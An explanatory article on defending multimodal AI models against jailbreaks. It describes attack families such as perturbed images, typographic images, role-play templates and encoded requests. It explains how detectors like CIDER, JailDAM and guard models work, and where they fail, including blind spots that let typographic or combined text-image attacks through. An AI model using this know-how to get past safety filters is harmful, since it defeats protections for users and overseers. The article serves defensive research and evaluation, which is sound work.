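# Model-independent and alignment-dependent defences against jailbreaks in multimodal models

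## What separates a model-independent defence from an alignment-dependent one?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give a harmful answer of the kind its developers trained it to refuse. Vision-language models, also called multimodal large language models, accept pictures alongside text. This gives attackers a second way in, because a picture can carry the harmful request or make a refusal less likely. Many defences try to catch such inputs. A defence is model-independent if its verdict on an input stays the same whichever model it protects (the target model). It is alignment-dependent if it takes its signal from the target model's own tendency to refuse, so the signal is weaker when that model's refusal training is poor.

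The contrast dates from *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which compared two detectors. CIDER, the paper's own detector, checks the image and prompt without using the target model, while JailGuard compares the target's answers to altered copies of the input. JailGuard's detection rate varied with the choice of target, whereas CIDER's stayed the same. The difference comes from how developers build these models and where the refusals originate.

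### How a vision-language model works

Most vision-language models have three parts, which *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes formally. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a projector maps them into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" together with the text prompt's tokens, layer by layer, and writes the answer. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a vector that later layers build on.

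The projector is often small. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, it is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Newer models still mostly follow this design. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes fusion through a vision encoder as the dominant approach and lists Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 among its examples.

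Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers do most of it on text, since harmful image-and-text examples are harder to collect, and so a vision-language model gets most of its refusals from the language model inside it. The training leaves a trace that researchers can measure. Take the average hidden state over harmful requests that the model refused, and subtract the average over harmless requests that it accepted. The result is the refusal direction:

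d = μ(refused) − μ(accepted)

Earlier work on text models showed that suppressing this direction removes refusals. D'Incà and colleagues computed the direction from text alone, then strengthened it while the model processed images. At most layers, the model then refused harmful images more often than safe ones, so at least part of what it learned about refusing text also applies to images.

### Why refusals learned on text carry over imperfectly

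Some of a model's safety alignment does not carry over from text to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 harmful images, generated a caption for each, and asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response for 86.9% of the captions about guns and 5.7% of the gun pictures. For LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 51.9% and 2.0%. Describing a photograph of a gun does little harm, so the low image figures probably overstate the danger, but this does not easily explain the gap between captions and images with the same content.

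One common explanation is forgetting. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that training a language model to handle images erodes its earlier safety training, and that the erosion is worse when developers update more of its parameters. That doesn't fit the three models above very well, because their scores on harmful captions stayed close to those of the language models they were built from. The models had kept their text refusals, but images didn't trigger them.

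The same experiments suggest a mechanism in which refusal begins at particular layers, when the last token attends to the harmful words. Masking those words at these layers damaged refusals more than masking them at other layers. The hidden states of an image at these layers also differ from those of a caption with the same meaning. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that in Qwen2-VL, successful and failed attacks look similar in the early layers, but when an attack succeeds, the image tokens' resemblance to unsafe concepts fades in the deeper layers.

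D'Incà and colleagues found a different obstacle in Gemma 3. Safe and harmful images both lay far along the refusal direction, because image inputs share a large component that points that way but is unrelated to safety. Subtracting the average hidden state of randomly coloured images separated the two groups, which showed that the safety signal was already present.

In early models, even an irrelevant picture was enough to suppress refusals. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, paired 1,110 harmful text requests with harmless images. Four of the five models they tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, though all five came close to 100% without the images.

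In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 472 harmful requests in many combinations of text and image. When the text was openly harmful, five models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture. The researchers then replaced the text with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when the picture showed a harmful scene, and from 62% to 100% when it showed the harmful request in writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues think the model decodes the lettering, and the decoded words trigger the refusals it learned on text.

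Their search for the neurons responsible for refusals supports this. On average, 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, accounted for much of the refusal of harmful text, and switching them off cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons, and switching those off had no consistent effect. The four natively multimodal models among the ten showed the same pattern as the language models with an encoder added afterwards.

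### The main families of attack

To make a *perturbed image*, an attacker adjusts the pixels until a harmful answer becomes more likely. This normally requires access to the internals of some model, but not always the target's, because a perturbation made on one model sometimes works on another with a similar encoder. The image may look ordinary to a person.

*Typographic images* show the harmful request as visible text, while the accompanying prompt looks harmless. *Query-related images* depict the subject of the request. They are often generated for the purpose, and many attacks add lettering to them. Xu and colleagues point out in the CIDER paper that text-extraction software can catch lettering, but a perturbed image contains no text to extract.

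*Text templates* wrap a harmful request in a role-play or a set of fake rules. They need no image, and current tests still include them. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, has templates collected from online platforms among its 22 attack variants. *Encoded requests* disguise the wording so that the target has to decode it. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a toolbox of 13 attacks and 15 defences, groups these with attacks that split a request between image and text so that neither half looks harmful alone.

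### Sorting defences by what they use

The usual classifications blur the distinction between CIDER and JailGuard. Jia and colleagues separate "off-model" defences, which work as plug-ins around the target, from "on-model" ones, which change its training or how it generates answers. Both detectors fall in the off-model group, under input pre-processing, although JailGuard must query the target to reach a verdict. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of prompt security, gets closer by grouping detectors according to whether they examine inputs, outputs or inner states. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses finer groups: hidden features, gradients, next-token scores, responses to altered inputs, and separate classifier models.

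The information a defence uses determines how much it depends on the target model. Some defences use only the input, so they can run before the target does anything. Others need the target's answers, which anyone who can query it can obtain. A third group needs the target's hidden states or its gradients (how small changes to the model's parameters would alter its output), which requires access to the model itself. A company that rents a model through an interface usually can't use defences in this third group.

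A defence labelled "model-agnostic" can still depend on the target model. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses the label for a detector that can be attached to any target, but the detector needs the target to describe each image it checks. An image generator then makes a picture from the description, and the detector compares that picture with the original. If the two differ too much, the original was probably manipulated. MirrorCheck is therefore model-dependent, and it will work less well if the target describes images badly.

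It does not depend on alignment, though. A target with no refusal training at all would serve, provided it described pictures accurately. A very cautious target might even do harm, because a refusal gives the image generator nothing useful to draw. (The method looks for descriptions that have gone wrong, so a typographic image that the target describes faithfully would presumably pass.)

Captioning can also be part of an alignment-dependent defence. In ECSO, the method of Gou and colleagues, the target model first answers normally and then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it is, the model captions the image and answers again from the caption, without the image. Any harmful content is now text, so the refusals the model learned on text can apply. This conversion would do little for a language model that never learned to refuse. On typographic images, ECSO raised the share of harmless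 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B by 42 percentage points, to 90%, though some of that gain may come from an added instruction to answer in a "harmless and ethical" way.

A separate guard that checks only the target's answer also falls between the two categories. Its results vary with the target, since different targets write different answers, but it checks the answer for harm and doesn't rely on the target showing reluctance. Hidden-state detectors are harder to classify. One that looks for refusal words in the hidden states depends on alignment by design, while a classifier trained on hidden states labelled harmful or harmless might detect the model's general representation of the topic.

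### One image through three defences

Suppose an image shows, in plain lettering, a request for instructions to break into someone's bank account. The text prompt asks only for the steps for the activity in the image.

A separate guard model has to decode the lettering in the image, connect it to the prompt, and match the combination to a kind of harm that its developers trained it to flag. Replacing the target model would not change the guard's verdict. However, the guard's own training has gaps, and if it misses the lettering and evaluates only the bland prompt, the attack reaches every target model behind it.

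*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an answer-based detector that sends altered copies of an input to the target model and flags the original if the answers diverge beyond a threshold. It assumes that attacks are fragile, so small changes will make some of the copies fail. For a jailbreak image, the clearest signal would be a mixture of refusals and compliant answers. The detector would have almost no signal if the target complied with every copy in much the same way, as a model with weak refusals can be expected to do.

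A hidden-state detector depends on finding a refusal signal that the model has suppressed. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the target model's hidden states match words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which can reveal an attack even when the final answer complies. Jiang and colleagues also found that this signal was weaker and appeared later in jailbreaks, and later still in those with generated images. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that current models often have a refusal signal for plain lettering that describes a crime. It is less certain that they have one for a photograph of the same crime.

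### Measuring whether a defence works

In a hypothetical test with 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, the detector flags 80 attacks, a detection rate of 80%, and 50 harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 5%. The other 20 attacks reach the target, which refuses 12 and gives harmful answers to 8. The attack success rate is therefore 8 out of 100, or 8%.

A weaker target behind the same detector might answer all 20. If the detector is model-independent, the detection rate is still 80%, but the attack success rate is 20%. Two targets can therefore differ in safety even when the detector's verdicts are identical.

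Many papers call the detection rate the true positive rate. DSR means "detection success rate" in the CIDER paper but "defence success rate" in the study of harmful captions, where it measures the target model's behaviour and involves no detector.

Most detectors give each input a score and count it as an attack if the score is above a chosen threshold. AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless inputs score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an attack and a harmless input, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

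A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly. In the example, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging either harmless input catches only one of the two attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same problem in four detectors that use model internals, including cases where AUROC was high but the detection rate for a particular family of attacks was low. They recommend reporting detection at a fixed, low false positive rate, and use 1% as their stricter setting. Harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks in ordinary use, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the imagined detector, with its 5% false positive rate, would raise about 60 false alarms for every attack it caught.

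## How can an image and prompt be screened without consulting the protected model?

A detector that doesn't use the target model must find evidence of an attack in the image and prompt alone. CIDER looks for traces of pixel optimisation by denoising the image and checking whether this makes it less similar to the prompt. JailDAM, a 2025 detector, learns what harmless inputs look like and flags inputs that don't fit. Both use embeddings, which are vectors that an encoder computes for texts and images. Inputs with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together.

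### The findings behind CIDER

Xu and colleagues suspected that optimising a perturbed image adds harmful meaning to it. Its embedding would then be closer to that of a harmful request than an ordinary photograph's embedding would be. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

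Their first experiment combined 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with five perturbed images and five photographs from ImageNet, a large image database. This gave 200 perturbed pairs and 200 clean ones. The encoders came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Xu and colleagues report four findings:

1. For the same request, perturbed images were almost always closer to it than clean images were.
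2. Similarity alone was a poor detector. It varied so much from request to request that the scores of perturbed and clean images overlapped.
3. Denoising made perturbed images less similar to the requests, but many of the denoised images still worked as jailbreaks.
4. The drop in similarity during denoising separated the two groups better than similarity itself, because clean images changed less.

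A deployed detector receives an image with no clean version to compare it with, so it uses a denoised copy as the baseline. Denoising is a weak defence on its own. When Xu and colleagues passed the denoised image to the target model instead of refusing, far more attacks succeeded.

It is less clear what the perturbed images carry. Xu and colleagues say they carry the main harmful content of the query. However, *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes the attack behind these images as optimising one universal image to accompany any harmful text. Such an image can't hold the details of 40 different requests, so it presumably carries something that harmful requests have in common.

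### CIDER step by step

CIDER first embeds the prompt and the original image and computes their similarity, s₀. It then runs a diffusion denoiser, a network that removes noise in small steps, for up to 350 iterations. After every 50 iterations it embeds the partly cleaned image and computes a new similarity, sₖ. It flags the input if the similarity has dropped by more than a threshold τ at any of these seven checks:

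s₀ − sₖ > τ for at least one k in {50, 100, …, 350}

where

s₀ = cos(prompt, original image)

sₖ = cos(prompt, image after k iterations)

The system answers a flagged input with a fixed refusal and doesn't send the request to the target model. Otherwise the target receives the original image, so denoising doesn't degrade the images that pass.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation, with a threshold of 0.04.

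| Pair | Similarity before | Lowest similarity after | Largest drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image, request A | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Refuse |
| Clean image, request A | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Clean image, request B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 | Pass |

Suppose the perturbed image's similarity falls from 0.24 to 0.23 after 50 iterations, 0.21 after 100 and 0.19 after 150. The drops from the original value are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and only the third exceeds the threshold. A cut-off on the original similarity would not have worked here, because any cut-off low enough to catch the perturbed image, at 0.24, would also catch the clean image paired with request B, at 0.27.

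### What the threshold does and does not establish

Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ by its passing rate, the share of clean pairs whose similarity drops by less than τ. They tried passing rates from 80% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, compared detection rates with false positive rates, and chose 95%. The false positive rate on the calibration pairs is therefore about 5%.

All of those pairs combined a clean image with a harmful request, which is rare in ordinary use. Someone who uploads a picture of a dog is more likely to ask about its breed, so the text and the image are about the same thing. Their similarity may start higher and have more room to fall when the denoiser blurs the details that identify the breed. The calibration contained no such pairs, so it can't rule this out. It shows that CIDER doesn't flag an image merely because the accompanying text is harmful, but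 it doesn't measure the false positive rate for everyday questions.

The calibration may also have used too few images. The paper implies that Xu and colleagues used the 200 clean pairs from their first experiment. If so, a 95% passing rate means 190 pairs passed, but those pairs contained only five different photographs. Screenshots, charts and medical scans could respond to denoising quite differently.

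Some evidence suggests that CIDER's false positive rate is higher in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues found that CIDER lowered scores on everyday image questions by roughly 30%, and they suspect its outright refusals are the cause. Weng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CIDER, found that it lowered performance on ordinary tasks too, possibly because it flags many clean inputs.

### How independent is CIDER?

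CIDER's verdict is independent of the target model but depends on the detector's own components. Its encoders come from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. A different pair would embed the same image and prompt differently, which would change the similarities and the size of the drop, so the threshold would need recalibrating. Xu and colleagues varied the denoiser but not the encoders. Replacing the diffusion model with an older filtering method gave similar protection to three of four open models and clearly worse protection to LLaVA.

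An operator could also replace LLaVA's encoders with those of the protected model. CIDER would then be model-dependent, since its results would change with the protected model. It still wouldn't be alignment-dependent, because the similarity calculation doesn't use that model's tendency to refuse.

Xu and colleagues found that one threshold worked for several target models. They think this is because the targets have similar language models, which represent harmful information in comparable ways, so similar attacks leave similar noise. But the detection rate could not have varied between targets in their main test, because the images and the detector stayed the same. One could test their explanation by perturbing separate sets of images against models with different encoders and comparing CIDER's detection rate on each set.

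CIDER was also tested on a second attack, ImgJP, which Weng and colleagues describe as optimising an image against an ensemble of three surrogate models, stand-ins for a target whose internals the attacker can't access. CIDER caught these images more often than those in its main test, which is some evidence that its signal isn't peculiar to one attack method.

### Which attacks does CIDER catch?

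Xu and colleagues report detection rates for three sets of perturbed images:

| Source of requests or attack | Pairs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, universal-image attack | 800 | 79.69% |
| RedTeam-2k requests, similar processing | 800 | 81.37% |
| ImgJP attack | 800 | 93.87% |

The HarmBench set used 160 requests that were not among the 40 in the first experiment. RedTeam-2k pools harmful questions from five datasets, and Xu and colleagues drew 200 of them at random. The similar rates on these two sets suggest that CIDER doesn't rely on the wording of particular requests. They provide less evidence about how it handles different images, because each set paired the same few images with many requests. The 160 HarmBench requests, for example, made 800 pairs, with five images per request. One attack image that CIDER handles badly could therefore account for many of the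 misses.

All three sets contain optimised perturbations, the only kind of attack for which Xu and colleagues designed CIDER. They describe its effectiveness against other kinds as uncertain. CIDER can be expected to fail on typographic images because the prompts that accompany them are bland, so it compares the image with a harmless sentence. A good denoiser should also leave the lettering legible, since it isn't noise.

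A re-test in July 2026 is consistent with this expectation but can't confirm it. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own implementation of CIDER on six kinds of image that carry a harmful request as text, including plain lettering, flowcharts, low-contrast text and grids that scatter the request among distractions. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs, the detector caught 1.0% of attacks. It caught half of the attacks only when it also flagged half of the harmless inputs.

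These scores come from a faulty implementation. Zhang and colleagues later discovered that it had computed similarities in the wrong embedding space of CLIP, the model that supplies LLaVA's image encoder. The implementation also used a substitute denoiser that cleans each image once, whereas the original method makes seven checks. The team has since corrected the code but has not repeated the test. They say a faithful version might separate the two groups better, and they don't offer the result as evidence about the published method. CIDER's design is still the stronger reason to doubt that it works on rendered text.

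Text-extraction software could cover this gap for lettering, but not for a picture that shows a harmful activity without words.

### How JailDAM models harmless inputs

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *JailDAM* to detect the "structure-based" jailbreaks that CIDER leaves out. These attacks hide a request in lettering or in the composition of an image. They also wanted to avoid training the detector on harmful examples, since new attacks keep appearing and many developers have no collection of them. Developers do usually have a written policy that lists forbidden kinds of content.

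JailDAM starts from such a policy. GPT-4o turns each forbidden category into a list of short concepts, such as "tracking pixels", "data breaches" and "phishing attempts" for privacy violations. Nian and colleagues used 40 concepts per category. CLIP then embeds each concept as a vector. Because CLIP was trained to place images near the texts that describe them, these vectors can be compared with image embeddings. Together they form a memory bank, P.

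For each new input, JailDAM computes how strongly the text and the image resemble the stored concepts:

z = softmax(E(x) · Pᵀ / √d)

Here E(x) is the CLIP embedding of the text or the image, and d is its number of dimensions. Softmax turns the similarities into positive scores that add up to 1. JailDAM does this separately for text and image and joins the results into a single profile.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it from the compressed version, then scores the profile. Nian and colleagues trained it only on profiles of harmless inputs, so it rebuilds similar profiles accurately. The harm score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt profiles, and JailDAM flags an input when this score exceeds a threshold.

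The memory bank also changes during use. When an input triggers an update, JailDAM subtracts a weighted sum of the most similar stored concepts from the input's embedding and replaces the least-used concept with the remainder. The paper describes the trigger inconsistently, first as an unusually strong match with a concept and elsewhere as a weak match with the whole bank. Updating raised the AUROC on all three attack collections tested, most on the typographic images of FigStep, where it rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

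JailDAM is model-independent because it never consults the protected model, but how it classifies an input can depend on the inputs it processed earlier. Two initially identical copies may classify the same input differently after a month of different traffic. An evaluation on a fixed sequence of inputs can't measure how much their classifications would diverge.

Nian and colleagues also built a complete defence, JailDAM-D. Unlike CIDER, it responds to flagged inputs by adding a warning to the prompt and asking the target model to refuse. The detector is still model-independent, but the protection depends on how well the target model follows the warning. With JailDAM-D in place, GPT-4o-mini refused all the attacks tested from the JailBreakV-28K collection, while CogVLM, an open model, refused 75%.

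### Why JailDAM mistakes novelty for malice

In Nian and colleagues' original test, JailDAM reached an overall AUROC of 0.955, higher than every other detector they tested. But all the harmless inputs, in both training and testing, came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general questions about images. JailDAM could therefore have scored well by recognising MM-Vet inputs, even if it could not recognise harmless inputs in general.

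Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. They trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet and measured how well it separated the remaining 20% from the attacks in MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with related images. They then tested the same trained detector again after adding two kinds of harmless input that were absent from its training data, medical images with questions and text-only instructions.

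| Measure | Familiar harmless inputs only | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Recall | 0.976 | 0.945 |

Recall, or the detection rate, hardly changed. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, was below 60% by the end.

Precision would have fallen somewhat even if JailDAM's false positive rate had stayed the same, because adding harmless inputs produces more false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, so its fall from 0.913 to 0.706 is better evidence that the new inputs were harder for JailDAM to tell from attacks.

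JailDAM's average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for harmless medical images. A higher error is treated as a sign of an attack, so the medical images appeared slightly more suspicious on average than actual jailbreaks. The text-only instructions had lower errors and were confused with attacks much less often.

This follows from the training. The autoencoder learned to rebuild profiles like those of MM-Vet, so a high error means that a profile is unlike MM-Vet. Attacks are unlike MM-Vet, and so are X-rays. Hua and colleagues compare the problem with the statistically optimal test, which uses the ratio

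p(x | malicious) / p(x | harmless)

This ratio is high only if an input is more typical of attacks than of harmless use. JailDAM in effect estimates only the denominator, from one benchmark, MM-Vet. An X-ray gets a high score because such images are rare in MM-Vet, even though they are also rare among attacks.

The memory of unsafe concepts doesn't prevent this, even though an X-ray has little to do with phishing or weapons, because the softmax discards the overall level of resemblance and keeps only the differences between concepts. As an invented example, suppose one input has scaled similarities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to three concepts, and another has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The second resembles all three concepts far more, yet both inputs get the same profile, about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The autoencoder therefore can't use such a profile to detect that an image resembles none of the forbidden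 concepts.

Hua and colleagues tried a fix that keeps JailDAM independent of the protected model. They trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. An X-ray that both autoencoders reconstruct poorly then gets a moderate score, while the second autoencoder should reconstruct an attack better than the first. On a broader test with text-only inputs, image inputs and a type of attack absent from the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 and the detection rate from 71% to 93%.

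Much of JailDAM's weakness therefore came from training on harmless inputs alone. With the repair, a developer needs a collection of attacks, so JailDAM loses its main convenience. The repair also lowers the false positive rate only from 27% to 24%, so the detector would still block about one harmless input in four at the threshold used in that test.

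## How do separately trained guard models work, and what can they fail to see?

The repaired version of JailDAM needed examples of attacks as well as harmless inputs. Guard models take that approach much further. Their developers label many thousands of inputs as safe or unsafe and train a language model to reproduce the labels. A guard can therefore judge what a user is requesting, whereas CIDER only measures how an image responds to denoising. The guard's verdict is independent of the target model but depends on the guard's own base model, its training data and the form in which the input arrives.

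### From a list of hazards to a verdict

Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter guard model that accepts text and images together. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a template that the operator fills in with a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The default list has 14 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the answer is "unsafe", gives the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

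For example, the guard might receive the earlier image, which contains a question in plain lettering about how to break into a bank account, with a prompt requesting the steps. If it classifies them correctly, it outputs "unsafe" with the code S2, for non-violent crimes, and the system returns a fixed refusal without calling the target model. If the guard outputs "safe", the target model receives the image and prompt unchanged.

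An operator can also run the guard on the target's answer, with the user's request as context, but only the check on the request is model-independent.

Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, engineers removed the router and the routed sub-networks and kept only the sub-network that every token shares. They then trained this smaller model on the data from two earlier guards, plus multilingual examples and examples with several images. The training data had roughly three text-only examples for every one with images.

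*Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* describes Meta's first guard model to accept images. For its training data, people wrote prompts to go with images, and in-house Llama models generated harmless answers and, with the help of jailbreak techniques, violating ones. Humans or a larger Llama model then labelled the examples. A guard trained this way can learn the mistakes of the model that labelled its data.

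According to Meta's documentation, Llama Guard 4 isn't designed to classify images without text, works best with English prompts, and doesn't support images made by generative AI. The last limit is a problem for a jailbreak defence, because attackers often generate images related to their queries.

Llama Guard 4 has the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, the models it was designed to accompany. A perturbed image that misleads this encoder could therefore mislead both the guard and the target model. The guard would still be model-independent, but it might fail on the same inputs as the target more often than a guard with a different encoder would.

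### Training a guard to reason before it answers

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one that handles text, images, video and audio, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They assembled 181,000 labelled examples from existing safety collections. They gave each example and its correct labels to large "teacher" models, which wrote step-by-step reasoning leading to those labels. Another model checked the reasoning over three rounds.

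Training had two stages. In the first, supervised training, the guard learned to imitate the teachers' reasoning and verdicts. Zhu and colleagues then sampled several answers from it for each training example and kept only the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These went into the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which answers that earn more than the average for their group become more likely. The reward is

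R = F × (A − C)

where

F = 1 if the answer follows the required format, otherwise 0

A = 0.5 for a correct label on the user's request + 0.5 for a correct label on the model's response

C = β · tanh(excess length / target length) if both labels are correct, otherwise 0

As an invented example, suppose the maximum penalty β is 0.2 and the target length is 400 tokens. A fully correct answer of 600 tokens receives a reward of 1 − 0.2 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.91. An answer of the same length with one wrong label receives 0.5, with no deduction for length. The guard therefore learns to be brief on cases it can already solve, without being pushed to shorten its reasoning on the others.

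During training, the guard labels a request with a model's response also in its input, so in use its verdict on the same request might change with the response. An operator who wants a model-independent verdict has to give the guard only the request.

Zhu and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version of their guard model scored much higher than Llama Guard 4 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one score and is high only when both are high. On requests with images, their model averaged 92.4 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 38.8. On text, the scores were 82.0 and 62.8.

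The gap on images probably overstates the difference between the two designs. Three of the five image benchmarks contain images without text, which Meta says its guard is not meant to classify. Four of the five also come from collections that supplied training data for GuardReasoner-Omni. Even if no example appears in both the training and test sets, GuardReasoner-Omni has learned what is labelled harmful in those collections.

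### What laboratories say they deploy for images

The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a separate multimodal model that checks every text and image input to OpenAI's image-generation tool. If any input violates policy, the system generates nothing. The same model also checks the finished image before the user receives it.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that reached the user. The last figure is low partly because the image generator often produced a safe image anyway, so it doesn't measure the monitor's detection rate.

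This account covers image generation, but not what happens when someone uploads a picture to a chatbot and asks a question about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with harmful combinations of text and image, but OpenAI ran them on the model without the surrounding safeguards. The card's discussion of jailbreaks mentions classifiers as an extra layer in production but doesn't specify whether they read images.

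A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. The card's executive summary describes these safeguards by subject and doesn't discuss images.

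Other companies offer image filters to developers. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists Amazon Bedrock filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes an image safety classifier with 4 billion parameters, but its existence isn't evidence that Google uses it to guard Gemini.

### How well current guards perform

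The broadest recent comparison is *Omni-UBench*, from October 2026, which contains about 184,000 examples from 37 sources. It covers both dedicated guards and general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. Besides harmful requests and jailbreaks, it includes three kinds of harmless input, which test for different mistakes:

- ordinary questions, to measure how often a guard interferes with normal use
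- harmless pictures, sounds and videos paired with stock sentences from known jailbreaks
- harmful inputs with the harmful part replaced by a blank image, silence or filler

The scores below combine text, images, audio and video, and higher is better. The balanced score is the cube root of the product of three scores: utility (ordinary questions), safety (the average score on harmful requests and jailbreaks) and reliability (the average score on the last two tests). For GuardReasoner-Omni and MultiGuard, the balanced score is calculated here from the published scores.

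| Model | Ordinary questions | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Stock sentences | Blanked inputs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 98.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 100 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 93.0 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 63.0 | 100 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B (guard) | 97.0 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 86.0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B (guard) | 73.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 99.6 | 77.7 |
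| MultiGuard (guard) | 96.3 | 71.8 | 95.2 | 29.7 | 23.1 | 59.7 |

A large general-purpose model with no special training as a guard did best, but it has 311 billion parameters, so screening every message with it would be expensive. MultiGuard had the highest jailbreak score of the five, but it also flagged most inputs from which the harmful content had been removed. Much of its high score may therefore come from flagging anything that looks like a jailbreak test.

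GuardReasoner-Omni-7B has a milder form of this problem. It caught 95% of FigStep's typographic images and 93% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench, compared with 77% and 35% for OmniGuard-7B. But it also flagged 74% of harmless pictures paired with stock jailbreak sentences, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown, while OmniGuard-7B flagged 3%. The sentences alone can't explain this, because GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged almost none of them when the image was blank. It seems to treat an ordinary picture as harmful when the text beside it is suspicious.

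Attackers can also trigger such false alarms deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies inputs designed to make four multimodal guards flag harmless content, which could stop legitimate users from getting answers.

### Where a guard's blind spots come from

Guards often miss harm that exists only in the combination of text and image. SIUO, one of the collections in *Omni-UBench*, pairs a harmless text with a harmless picture that together make an unsafe request. The models tested caught 39% of these requests on average, ranging from 8% for OmniGuard-7B to 73% for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B.

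A related test in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) used requests to an audio and video generator, each spread over four kinds of input. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 88% of direct requests when all four parts were harmful and 56% when only one was. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* that many such failures can't be detected from the pixels or words alone and only emerge when the target combines them. A multimodal guard also combines them, so it could in principle catch SIUO cases, but it may combine them differently from the target.

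Guards can also miss harmful requests when the wording is disguised. CipherChat, another collection in *Omni-UBench*, writes such requests in codes such as Morse. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B and OmniGuard-7B caught none of them, and neither did Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the general model that both guards were built from. *Omni-UBench*'s own guard, trained from the same base, caught 75%, so the base can support better detection and the difference came from training. However, that guard also flagged 77% of the blanked images and 88% of the harmless pictures with stock sentences.

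Training data can also make a guard look more general than it is. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught every harmful input in VLSBench, which Zhu and colleagues list among its training sources. It caught 8% of harmful videos from Omni-SafetyBench, which is not on their list, although it had trained on other harmful videos. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a guard will catch a new kind of attack.

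### When the request is in the picture and the guard reads only text

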